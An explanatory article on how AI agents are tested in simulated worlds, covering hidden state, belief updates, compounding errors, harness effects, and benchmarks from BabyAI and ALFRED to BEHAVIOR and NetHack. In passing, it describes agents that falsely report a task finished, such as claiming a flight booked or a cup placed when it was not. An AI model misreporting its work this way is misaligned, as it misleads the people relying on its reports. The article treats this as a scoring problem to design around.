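# Testing AI agents in games and simulated worlds: grounding, long-horizon planning and error recovery

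## What is measured: hidden state, grounding, planning and recovery

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting, reading the result and acting again. Researchers test agents in simulated worlds, such as a kitchen described in text, a grid of rooms with coloured doors, a video game, or a copy of an office computer with its inbox and spreadsheets. Most current tests use language-model agents, in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses the actions. To do well, the agent has to connect words to the right things around it, keep to a goal over many steps and recover from its own mistakes, usually while much of the world is out of sight. Scores on these tests have risen very fast, but how much one can infer from a high score about an agent's behaviour outside the test depends on exactly what the test measured.

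### One run of a test

*Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues, 2026) tests a small language model in BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, doors and keys that dates from 2018. The simulator lays out a room at random and gives the agent a mission in plain English, such as putting one object next to another. It then sends an observation, a description of what the agent can see from its position, which is only part of the room. The agent answers with one action, such as turning left or picking something up. The simulator applies the action and sends the next observation, and this repeats until the agent completes the mission or runs out of steps. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Because layouts differ and a language model's output varies even on the same layout, the paper reports the share of successes across 20 layouts with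 six runs on each.

The score should come from the state of the world, never from the agent's account of it. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight. The score should depend on whether the reservation exists in the database.

### Hidden state and the belief update

A BabyAI agent cannot see behind a closed door. Its world is a partially observable environment, one in which the agent's observations do not reveal everything that matters for its next action. The standard mathematical description of such a world is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought into AI from operations research. It has six parts:

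- a set of states $S$, the ways the world could be at a given moment;
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward $R(s,a)$, the expected payoff for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a set of observations $\Omega$, the things the agent can perceive;
- observation probabilities $O(s',a,o)$, the chance of perceiving $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

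"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over time.

Since the agent never sees the state itself, the best it can do is keep a belief state: the probabilities it should give to each possible hidden state, given all it has seen and done. Call the current belief $b$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief in a state $s'$ is

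$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum in the numerator predicts where the action has probably taken the world. The factor in front of it corrects the prediction, raising the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowering that of the others. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A belief state calculated this way contains everything from the past that is relevant to the present state, so a complete log of the run would add no information about that state.

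Suppose a key is in drawer A or drawer B with equal probability. The drawers are cluttered, and a look in the right one finds the key only 80% of the time. The agent looks in A and finds nothing. Looking does not move the key, so the prediction step leaves both probabilities at 1/2. If the key is in A, the chance of finding nothing was 0.2. If it is in B, the chance was 1. So

$$\Pr(A \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.1}{0.6} = \frac{1}{6}$$

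The key is now in drawer B with probability 5/6. A look there will find it with probability 2/3, compared with 2/15 for a second look in A. If the look in B fails too, the probabilities return to 1/2 each, and the agent should search both drawers again. An agent that rules out a drawer after one look will wrongly report the key missing in one run out of five.

When actions change the state, the prediction step has more effect on the agent's belief. Kaelbling and colleagues use a corridor of four squares, in which the third from the west is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes west. An agent starts with probability 1/3 on each ordinary square, moves east and does not see the goal. It now assigns 10% to the westernmost square, 45% to the second and 45% to the easternmost. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal,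 the probability of the easternmost square rises to 73.6%. The agent now has a fair idea of where it is, even though it has seen only identical squares. The model therefore does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because most do both.

Language-model agents do not normally calculate a belief state. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) argues that they accumulate text about the past without tracking probabilities, so two histories that justify the same belief can lead to different actions just because they are worded differently. The paper says such agents also commit to one hypothesis while the evidence is still ambiguous, become overconfident after a single informative observation, and drift as the history grows. It proposes a separate program that computes the belief state and shows the model only that. Someone must first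 specify the transition and observation probabilities, which is easy for two drawers and very hard for a large video game. In most tests, the belief state is therefore a standard for judging an agent's choices.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that, in a partly hidden maze, GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model of late 2025, moved towards dead ends it had already seen. Its written reasoning covered the current view but not its past moves. This was an informal observation from early trials, with no measure of how often it happened, and the model is now old.

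### Three abilities in one kitchen

For example, an agent in a small kitchen with two drawers is told to take the blue cup out of the locked cupboard and set it on the table. The key is in one of the drawers, and the agent has a limited number of steps.

Grounding means connecting words or plans to the right objects, places and actions in what the agent perceives. An agent fails at grounding if it finds the key, opens the cupboard and puts the blue bowl on the table when it was asked for a different bowl.

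Planning means deciding which steps to take and in what order. Another agent can tell a cup from a bowl, but it walks to the cupboard first, although it was told that the cupboard is locked. It then crosses the kitchen to search the drawers, returns with the key, and runs out of steps while still holding the cup.

Error recovery means noticing that something has gone wrong, finding the cause and getting back on course. Here the agent correctly goes for the key first, but the lock sticks when it turns the key. The agent continues with its plan even though the simulator returns a message that the door has not opened. It reaches for the cup, walks to the table without it, tries to put it down and reports that it has finished.

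All three runs end without a cup on the table, so they all score 0, even though the failures need very different fixes. Successes are just as hard to interpret. An agent that confuses cups with bowls will pick the right one about half the time if the cupboard holds one of each, and a run in which the lock happens not to stick doesn't test recovery. To measure each ability separately, a tester has to vary the task by asking the agent only to point out the cup, giving it a complete plan, or starting it halfway through a run that has already gone wrong.

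Failed runs suggest that recovery deserves separate attention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them looking up answers to questions. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The original mistake came a median of 18% of the way through the run. These were not games, and a language model did the annotating, so I would not rely on the exact percentages, but the pattern is the same as in the stuck lock example.

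An agent's visible mistake often results from an earlier one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sorts 6,967 agent mistakes into families, of which execution (a wrong or badly formed action) accounts for 45.1% and planning for 24.0%. Only 35% of the execution mistakes and 46% of the planning mistakes were original, meaning not caused by an earlier mistake. Execution mistakes outnumber planning mistakes by nearly two to one overall, but only by roughly 1,100 to 770 among original mistakes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lets its failure categories overlap for a related reason. A bad plan may come from a forgotten constraint, in which case a running list of constraints would help more than extra training in planning.

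### How errors compound

A task's horizon is the number of dependent steps between its start and its completion. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) stress in *The Horizon Gap* that this is a property of the task and does not depend on which agent attempts it. An agent can take many more steps than this, because failed attempts add steps.

Suppose each step goes right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the task. Two steps both go right with probability $p \times p$, three with $p^3$, and a task of $H$ steps succeeds with probability

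$$\Pr(\text{success}) = p^{H}$$

If the agent catches and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, a step does lasting damage with probability $(1-p)(1-r)$, and the chance of success becomes $(1-(1-p)(1-r))^H$. With 99% reliability and 90% of errors repaired, the chance of lasting damage per step falls from 1% to 0.1%.

| Steps | 99% reliable, no repair | 99% reliable, 90% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
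| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 69 | 50% | 93% |
| 318 | 4% | 73% |

The last row uses Claude Opus 4.7's average number of tool calls per task in *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), a set of long desktop tasks. The row illustrates the arithmetic and does not predict the model's score, since some of those calls were surely unnecessary or repeated.

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that steps are independent. It gives every step the same reliability whatever came before, and the version with repair also assumes that each repair is immediate and uses no extra steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula without repair as an illustration, but also reports experiments in which some models made more errors once their input contained earlier errors. If steps are not independent, the true success rate can be above or below $p^H$.

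Wang and colleagues sketch a model in which an error can persist without ending the run. A run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, about one run in ten has not failed after 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about six in ten have not failed by then. The parameters are invented, but recovery matters as much here as in the simpler formula.

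### Success rate and progress score

A success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes in full. On long tasks, it can fail to distinguish between agents. Over 318 steps, the formula gives a success rate of 0.2% for an agent with 98% reliability per step and practically zero for one with 95%, so both would probably score 0 on a test of a hundred tasks. Many tests therefore add a progress score, which gives partial credit for the milestones or checkpoints reached.

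*OSWorld 2.0* checks the final state of each task against about 27 checkpoints on average. In June 2026, its best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8 and limited to 500 steps, had a progress score of 54.8% and a success rate of 20.6%. The success rate matters to someone who needs an expense claim submitted, while the progress score helps researchers see whether an agent is getting closer to completing the tasks.

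A progress score also depends on where the designers put the checkpoints. If ten easy checkpoints come before one hard one, an agent stuck at the hard one will look nearly finished. *PlaySuite* (2026), a benchmark built from 5,734 games, warns against reading its average progress score as the fraction of a game completed. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) breaks each task into an average of 9.2 subgoals that depend on one another in sequence, making it easier to see where an agent got stuck.

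### The harness

A language model takes in text or images and returns text, so it cannot open a drawer by itself. The harness is the software that supplies the model's observations, tools and memory and carries out its actions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, divide the harness's work into six parts. The harness turns raw signals from the world into input the model can read, selects which instructions and past events to include, and decides when to call the model again, retry or stop. It also translates the model's reply into an action the world accepts, stores notes between steps, and enforces permissions and budgets.

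Each of these choices can change what a test measures. If the harness lists the objects in the kitchen by name, the model never has to recognise a cup in a picture. Many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the history of a long run with a shorter summary so that the model can continue. If the summary omits the failed search of drawer A, the model may well look there again. A harness can also pass on privileged information, which is facts about the world's state that a human player would have to see and interpret, or could not see at all. If the harness reports the key's location, the model no longer has to deal with hidden state.

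An agent's score depends on the harness as well as the model, and the harness's effect can be large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% with one harness and 55.4% with another on a set of software-repair tasks. In the BabyAI tests, Fernandes and colleagues' standard agent never succeeded in putting one object next to another. The same model reached 72.5% on that task when one call to it described the scene, a second chose the action, and an automatic procedure had improved the instructions for both. Those instructions started from a version that included hints about navigation and what counts as finishing, so part of the gain came from knowledge that people supplied.

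### Why researchers use games, and what it costs

Games are fast and cheap to run, and most of them keep score. A simulator can start a thousand agents from the same position, which isn't possible in a real kitchen. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses games with deterministic outcomes, so researchers can replay a run and inspect the mistake. *OSWorld 2.0* uses its own versions of email, banking and chat sites because live websites change their layout and block automated visitors.

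Many simulators are less realistic because they pause until the agent acts, whereas the real world keeps changing while a model computes its next move. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes tests that pause the game in this way, and notes that even then agents often advance towards the objective without reaching it.

Familiar games pose a different problem, because a model may have read a walkthrough during training. *AI GameStore* (2026) lists this among the obstacles to using commercial games directly, along with copyright and the slowness of models in real-time play, and proposes rebuilt, standardised versions instead. *Learn2Play Bench* invents rules that contradict common sense. In one of its games, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted. Such rules make prior knowledge less useful, but they also make the game even less like the real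 world.

Simulators also let a tester undo an agent's mistakes by restoring the kitchen, or a test database, after every failed run. In real use, an agent can't take back an email it has sent to the wrong person.

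## Following instructions in simulated homes, 2018 onwards

Grounding became measurable once a program could both generate an instruction and check whether an agent had carried it out. BabyAI did this in 2018 with a language small enough to define completely. Later simulators replaced its coloured squares with photographs of real buildings, then with kitchens where an agent can slice and heat things. In the most recent ones, the agent has to do housework by controlling a two-armed robot.

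### BabyAI

In *BabyAI*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) studied how many examples an agent needs before it understands instructions. Their agent receives an instruction and a set of codes, rather than a picture, for what each square contains in the 7-by-7 patch in front of it. It can move around, pick up and drop objects, and open doors, some of which need a key of the same colour. A grammar generates about $2.48 \times 10^{19}$ possible instructions, such as "put a ball next to the blue door". A separate program checks the agent's actions against the meaning of the instruction, so any red door counts for "go to a red door". The score is the success rate within a step limit.

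The 19 levels separate different abilities. In the easiest, the agent has to reach the only object in the room, which it can do without understanding the instruction. Levels with several objects test grounding, because the agent has to pick out the one that the instruction names. The hardest level adds mazes, blocked paths and locked doors that the instruction doesn't mention, so the agent has to work out that it needs a key.

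Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained a neural network on each level with a million demonstrations from a scripted bot, a program with a hand-written strategy. The network completed 99.8% of missions to reach a named object in a single room, and 77% of missions at the hardest level. In *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) raised the hardest-level figure to 90.4% with small changes to the network. The original network needed roughly 150,000 to 190,000 demonstrations to reach 99% on the single-room level. The 2018 paper estimated that this number would have to fall at least a thousandfold before a human could realistically do the teaching.

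BabyAI also makes grounding easier than in a real room, because its codes identify objects such as the red ball and the agent doesn't have to recognise them by sight.

### Room-to-Room and path-weighted success

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) introduced Room-to-Room, in which an agent follows written directions through a simulator built from images of real buildings. The dataset has 7,189 paths in 90 buildings, with three sets of directions for each path, according to *Active Visual Information Gathering for Vision-Language Navigation* (2020). In the original version, the agent sees the view ahead and can go forward, turn left or right, tilt its camera up or down, or end the run. In the later version that *LangNav* (2023) describes, the agent sees in every direction and picks the next viewpoint directly. Nothing in the building changes, so the agent only has to deal with not having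 seen all of it.

Success usually means stopping within 3 metres of the goal. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) also describes an "oracle" success rate, which counts every run that came within that distance at any point. If the oracle rate is much higher than the ordinary success rate, the agent often reaches the right place but doesn't stop there.

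Neither measure penalises an agent for wandering through the whole building first. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) therefore proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} s_k \min\left(1, \frac{L_k}{D_k}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $s_k$ is 1 if run $k$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, $L_k$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $D_k$ is the distance the agent actually travelled. The minimum caps each run's score at 1, which an agent could otherwise exceed by stopping a little short of the goal.

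Suppose an agent makes four runs, each with a shortest path of 10 metres. It succeeds in the first three after travelling 10, 12.5 and 20 metres, and in the fourth it travels 10 metres and stops in the wrong room. The runs contribute 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, so

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0}{4} = 0.575$$

The success rate is 75%.

In the 2018 proposal, an SPL of 0.5 counted as a good level in a reasonably complex building that the agent had not seen before. That score is ambiguous because an agent gets 0.5 if it succeeds half the time by the best route, and also if it always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. *SmallPlan* (2025) repeats this point from the original proposal. SPL also penalizes searching, because the shortest path assumes a map. An agent that sensibly checks two rooms for a hidden object therefore loses points for visiting the first one.

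### Agents that cannot see or cannot read

In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) tested how well an agent could do on Room-to-Room with part of its input missing. They retrained the published network with the images or the directions replaced by zeros. The network kept its size and structure, and every version still received its own previous action and a list of available moves, which showed, for example, when the agent was facing a wall.

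| Input to the agent | Success in buildings seen in training | Success in new buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Images and directions | 27.1% | 19.6% |
| Directions only | 23.0% | 22.1% |
| Images only | 21.2% | 16.6% |
| Neither | 18.5% | 17.1% |

In new buildings, the agent without images did better than the agent with them. Even the agent with neither images nor instructions beat a simple program that chose a random direction and took up to five steps forward. That program succeeded 16.3% of the time.

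These agents could do this because the routes follow patterns. Correct routes almost never turn left immediately after turning right, and they tend to go forward a typical number of steps. Directions such as "turn right" help even an agent that sees nothing, especially if it knows when a wall blocks its way.

The ranking depended on the training method. In the runs above, the agents practised only along correct routes. When Thomason and colleagues let them follow their own choices during training, so that they saw more of each building, the full agent reached 21.8% in new buildings. The agent without images reached 13.9% and the agent without directions 13.3%, which is reasonable evidence that the full agent was combining the two inputs. But its 21.8% is no better than the 22.1% that the agent without images reached with the earlier method, so the score alone would not have shown whether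 it was combining them.

The same problem appeared in a test that asks agents questions about a simulated house. A network given only the question was right 48.8% of the time, compared with 64.0% for the full network. For instance, half of the answers about the colour of the bathtub were "grey".

An agent given no images or no directions can't connect the words to the building, so it can't be grounding the instruction, whatever it scores. If an agent with both inputs scores about the same, it may have learned the same shortcuts. The evidence for grounding is therefore how far it outscores the best agent with an input missing, and this lead can be much smaller than its lead over random choices. A small lead doesn't prove that the agent ignores one of its inputs, since the two agents may be succeeding on different routes.

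### ALFRED

Room-to-Room agents only have to reach a location. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives agents household tasks that also require them to move and change objects, such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. The benchmark has 120 simulated kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. A planning program with complete knowledge of each room produced 8,055 demonstrations, averaging 50 steps each. People watched videos of the demonstrations and wrote 25,743 sets of instructions, each with an overall goal and a description of the steps.

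The agent reads the instructions but sees the room only from its own position. It has 13 actions: five for moving and looking around, seven for handling objects, and one for stopping. To pick up, open or slice an object, the agent also has to mark the object's pixels in the image. An agent that knows it should pick up a knife next can still fail because it can't find the knife in the image. Some mistakes are permanent. For example, an agent that slices the only apple can no longer put a whole one in the fridge. A run ends after 1,000 steps or once more than ten actions have failed.

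ALFRED has both a success rate and a progress score, which is the fraction of a task's conditions that the agent meets. Putting a hot slice of potato on the counter has four conditions: a potato has been sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the hot slice is the one on the counter. An agent that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter gets 2/4. Each score also has a path-weighted version, which compares the number of actions the agent took with the number in the planner's demonstration.

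In 2019, the network that did best in rooms from its training data completed 4.0% of the test tasks in those rooms (about 61 of 1,533) and 0.4% of those in unfamiliar rooms (about 6 of 1,529). Five people, using the same actions through a keyboard and mouse, completed 91% of a sample of 100 tasks in the unfamiliar rooms. Their score weighted by path length was 86%, so their routes were only slightly longer than the planner's.

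The tasks in familiar rooms were also new to the network, so the difference between 4.0% and 0.4% comes mainly from the rooms and the objects in them. But both numbers are so close to zero that it is hard to tell from them what went wrong. In a more informative test, Shridhar and colleagues moved the agent along the planner's path to a given point and then asked it to complete only the next sub-goal. The table gives path-weighted success for some of these sub-goals.

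| Sub-goal | Full network, familiar rooms | Full network, new rooms | No instructions, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 51% | 22% | 17% |
| Pick it up | 32% | 21% | 9% |
| Put it somewhere | 81% | 46% | 31% |
| Switch something on or off | 100% | 32% | 4% |
| Heat it | 85% | 89% | 86% |
| Average of all eight kinds | 68% | 46% | 30% |

The network's performance dropped most on tasks where it had to find its way or recognise an unfamiliar object. Part of what it had learned was how the training rooms looked, and this did not carry over to new rooms. Heating was unaffected because microwaves look much the same in every kitchen. Heating also shows that an agent can score highly without grounding, since an agent given no instructions did nearly as well.

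The averages help explain why success on whole tasks collapsed. ALFRED tasks have 7.5 sub-goals on average. If each succeeded independently at the average rate, the formula for compounding errors would predict

$$0.68^{7.5} \approx 5.5\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.46^{7.5} \approx 0.3\%$$

for familiar and new rooms. The measured success rates in the same sets of rooms were 3.7% and 0.0%. The calculation is rough, because some kinds of sub-goal are more common than others and the averages include a penalty for long paths. Still, a drop of about a third in the reliability of each sub-goal is enough to eliminate nearly all complete successes.

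The progress score made this hard to see. In new rooms, it was 7.0% for the full network and 6.6% for both the version without images and the version without instructions, so almost none of the 2019 network's partial credit depended on combining images with instructions. The network also lost track of what it had already done, and sometimes heated the same egg several times.

### ALFWorld

*ALFWorld* (2020) made ALFRED's household tasks available as text as well as images, so that researchers could study deciding what to do separately from seeing and handling things. In the text version, the agent reads a description of the room, which lists items such as "armchair 1" and "coffeetable 1", and then its task. It answers with a command. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten kinds of command, including going to an object, opening it,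 taking something from it and heating something with it. The agent's score depends on whether it finishes the task. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) gives the usual split as 3,553 tasks for training and, for evaluation, 140 in familiar rooms and 134 in unfamiliar ones.

ALFWorld's text names every object, as BabyAI's codes do, and a single command to heat a potato replaces the separate steps of opening the microwave, putting the potato in and switching the microwave on. The agent still has to search closed drawers, do things in the right order and remember where it has looked. Language models could play ALFWorld without vision because it is in text, which made it convenient for testing them.

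Success in the text version is a poor predictor of success with images, where recognising objects can still be the main difficulty. *RoboAgent* (2026) examined all of its system's failures on EB-ALFRED, a recent version of ALFRED for models that take images. About half came from visual grounding, even though the simulator could handle the details of movement.

### From choosing actions to moving a robot

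Scores from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, because current models read instructions and interpret images far better than the networks of 2019. The tests have also changed. *EmbodiedBench* (2025), which includes EB-ALFRED, has 1,128 tasks in four environments, ranging from household tasks with high-level commands to detailed robot control. It sorts tasks into six subsets for abilities such as spatial awareness, common sense and long-term planning, which makes a weakness in one of them easier to see. It tested 19 models, all from early 2025 or before.

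In October 2026, *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* ran nine newer models on ALFRED, with at most 8 model calls, 120 simulator steps and 20 minutes per task. These limits differ so much from the original ones that scores under them wouldn't be directly comparable with the 2019 results. The paper also shows differences in speed, which path length doesn't measure. On one ALFWorld task, OpenAI's Sol needed six calls and Anthropic's Fable seven, but Sol took 434 seconds and Fable 198. One task can't show which model is generally faster, but seven minutes is too long for a household robot to spend finding a pillow.

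The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition that started in 2025, removes the high-level commands. The agent controls a simulated robot with a wheeled base, two arms and three cameras, one on its head and one on each wrist. Tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. In the first competition, tasks took 6.6 minutes on average and the longest averaged 14 minutes, according to the winning team's report, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025). The competition ranks entries by Q-score, the fraction of a task's goal conditions that hold at the end.

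The first winner of the BEHAVIOR Challenge had a Q-score of 0.260 and a success rate of 12.4% on held-out test runs (BEHAVIOR Challenge, *Challenge Leaderboard*, 2025). A year later, the winner reached 0.683 and 48.2%, according to the official results reported in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Their own system came second with 41.2%. The 2026 competition had 100 tasks instead of 50, and its time limit was 1.5 times the average human time instead of twice. In the team's own evaluation, He and colleagues' system completed 38.1% of runs on the original 50 tasks, so easier new tasks do not explain the improvement.

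These figures come from one attempt per test run. When He and colleagues kept the best result for each starting situation from all their past evaluations, which used various settings, the success rate rose from about 41% to 79.5%. The rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbid this kind of selection.

BEHAVIOR is also a much weaker test of language than its descriptions of household tasks suggest. Every team receives 200 demonstrations of each task in the test. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) explain that their 2025 system, which won the first competition, did not read instructions. It used a learned code for each task instead, as does their 2026 system, which came ninth. The competition measures whether a robot can recognise objects and carry out a long task, but not whether it would understand an unfamiliar request.

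Small changes to a familiar task can lower an agent's score. Larchenko and colleagues' Q-score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 in 2025 to 0 in 2026. In seven of the ten new runs, the tray was about 41 cm lower in the fridge than in any of the training demonstrations. The other three runs failed as well, so the tray's position was probably not the only cause.

### What fails most often in 2026

A Q-score doesn't identify the step that went wrong. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that even scores with partial credit can mix up errors of understanding, perception, navigation and handling. Larchenko and colleagues therefore labelled their failures by hand on ten tasks from both competitions. The most common cause by far, with about 30 failed runs in each year, was poor dexterity, usually a failure to pick up or place an object accurately. Failures from doing things in the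 wrong order fell from 13 to about 7, and failures from falling over fell from about 7 to between 4 and 5. Full success on these tasks rose from 20% to 36%.

The number of dexterity failures stayed high partly because the robot had improved in other ways, so more runs now reach a difficult grasp. One team labelled its own system's failures, so the proportions may not hold for the winner, but the pattern fits the team's experience with a very different kind of agent.

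That agent was GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, which the team tested on 14 tasks where its own system was weak. Astra first practised on training versions of each task, where it could save and restore the scene and check which goal conditions it had met. During the test, it had access only to the cameras and the state of the robot's body. It wrote short programs that set a target for the hand or the base, and ordinary control software worked out the joint movements. Its average Q-score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the team's system. The comparison favours Astra because the team chose tasks partly by how well it did in trials. Astra was also about 17 times slower than real time, and the simulator was paused while the model ran. It still struggled mostly with physical actions, such as pouring and precise placement, though it could also get stuck in a loop when a task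 looked complete but wasn't.

A SenseNova system cited by He and colleagues used Astra on all 100 tasks and completed 37% of them, with one run per task. Each task took more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), including preparation.

Planning can help even when a robot has poor dexterity, because an agent that notices a missed grasp can try again. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) compared a learned controller on its own with a system in which a language model planned and directed the robot's skills. Over 100 runs on five BEHAVIOR tasks, the controller alone succeeded in 7% and the system with the language model in 37%. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) started from a stronger controller and found a smaller gain. Adding a model that diagnosed failures and suggested corrections raised full success from 40.6% to 45.4%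 on the public versions of the 100 tasks. The official hidden-test results list a system of the same name at 32.0%, though it may be a different version.

Trying again helps only if the next attempt is different. The same work had a real robot make coffee and measured how often it recovered after failing to handle the filter. The unchanged controller recovered in 14 of 100 attempts at one step and 8 of 100 at another. Adding a component that used the history of the failed attempt to adjust the next movement raised these to 94 and 82.

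## Scripted bots against learned players in NetHack and Minecraft, 2019–2023

From 2019, NetHack and Minecraft became standard tests of long-horizon play. A win in NetHack, a dungeon game, can take hundreds of thousands of turns, and a skilled Minecraft player needs about 24,000 actions to make a diamond tool, compared with about 50 steps for ALFRED's household tasks. Both games had competitions that accepted hand-written programs as well as trained neural networks, so the two approaches can be compared directly.

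### Why NetHack is hard

NetHack dates from 1987 and runs in a text terminal, using letters and symbols to show walls, monsters and objects. The player has to descend through more than 50 levels, find the Amulet of Yendor, escape with it through five final levels and offer it to a god. Players call this "ascending".

In NetHack, the hero has only one life, and after a death the player starts again in a new, randomly generated dungeon, so an agent can't memorise a route. The game hides the parts of a level that the hero can't see, and monsters keep moving there. It also hides what objects do. The effect of a purple-red potion, for example, changes from one game to the next, and the player has to work it out each time.

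Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, illustrate the difficulty with an island guarded by Medusa. The surrounding water rusts weapons and washes the writing off scrolls, and a kraken in it can drown the hero. A can of grease protects against all of this unless it is cursed, in which case the hero's hands become slippery and the hero drops the weapon. Medusa's gaze kills instantly, so the hero needs a towel as a blindfold or a mirror to reflect it back at her. The game has over 450 items and 580 types of monster, and many players learn about them from guides.

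### The first learned agents

Küttler and colleagues connected the complete game of NetHack to the software researchers use for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Their environment ran about 14,400 steps per second on a laptop, compared with about 60 for a Minecraft environment. Speed matters because these agents need millions or billions of steps of practice.

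The environment also gives agents some privileged information, such as a code number for each symbol that distinguishes monsters sharing the same letter on the screen.

Küttler and colleagues proposed to call NetHack solved when an agent wins ten games in a row with random characters, in dungeons it didn't train on. The longest human winning streak on a popular public server was 61, though players there could choose their characters. Because learned agents looked far from reaching this goal, the paper recommended comparing them by in-game score in the meantime.

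The first agents tested in the NetHack Learning Environment trained for a billion steps. They found the stairs to the next level in 50% to 80% of games, depending on the character, and learned to kick in locked doors. Agents trained to raise the score averaged 748 points as a monk but only 11 as a tourist, a much weaker character. Agents trained on a small set of dungeons did well in those but badly in new ones. The difference became small once the training set had at least 1,000 dungeons.

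### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

The 2021 NetHack Challenge at the AI conference NeurIPS attracted 483 entrants and 631 submissions. Teams could enter any kind of program. The organisers ranked the finalists by number of wins, then median score, then mean score, over 4,096 games with varying characters. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that no entry came close to winning a game, so the median score decided the ranking.

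Hand-written bots took the top three places in the NetHack Challenge at NeurIPS 2021. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural category. That entry was a hybrid that used a trained network for fighting and hand-written rules for everything else. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) reported a larger gap between bots and neural agents, of more than four times, possibly because they did not count the hybrid as neural.

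AutoAscend was still a weak player. Hambro and colleagues describe a score of 5,300 as just above a beginner's, and human players average 6.98 million in the games they win. AutoAscend did best as a Valkyrie, a strong fighter, according to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024). About one in 20 of its Valkyries scored more than 30,000, and about one in 20 reached dungeon level 10, a fifth of the way to the bottom, though usually not in the same game.

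### How AutoAscend works

AutoAscend repeats the same cycle throughout the game:

1. It reads the screen and updates its record of the game. The record covers every level visited so far, including stairs, shops, traps, objects lying under other objects, the age of corpses and how often the bot has searched each square.
2. It picks a strategy, such as exploring, fighting or emergency healing. Piterbarg and colleagues count eleven main strategies in its code. Each has conditions that start or interrupt it, so a monster coming into view interrupts exploration, and low health interrupts the fight.
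3. The strategy picks an action. In a fight, the bot scores 34 options and takes the best. It can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, wait, or write "Elbereth" on the floor, a word that scares off many monsters.
4. It translates the action into key presses. Throwing a dagger, for example, takes three: one for "throw", one for the dagger and one for the direction.

The record in the first step partly serves as a belief state, but without probabilities. To identify an unknown object, the bot checks the price a shopkeeper asks, tests wands by engraving with them and eliminates possibilities. Each appearance belongs to exactly one kind of object, so if the bot knows what the purple-red potion is, it can rule out that kind for potions that look different.

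AutoAscend also has routines for particular dangers. In NetHack's Sokoban levels, the player solves puzzles by pushing boulders, and a wrong push can block the way permanently. The bot has a solver for these levels and checks whether a monster is in the way before a risky push.

Its programmers supplied all of this knowledge. They took the formulas for combat damage from NetHack's source code and its fan-written wiki. They also wrote three rules for food: eat fresh, safe corpses until full; eat stored food when hungry; and when fainting, pray, but at most once every 500 turns. Despite these rules, the hero fainted from hunger in 93% of games, and about a third of games ended while it was unconscious from hunger.

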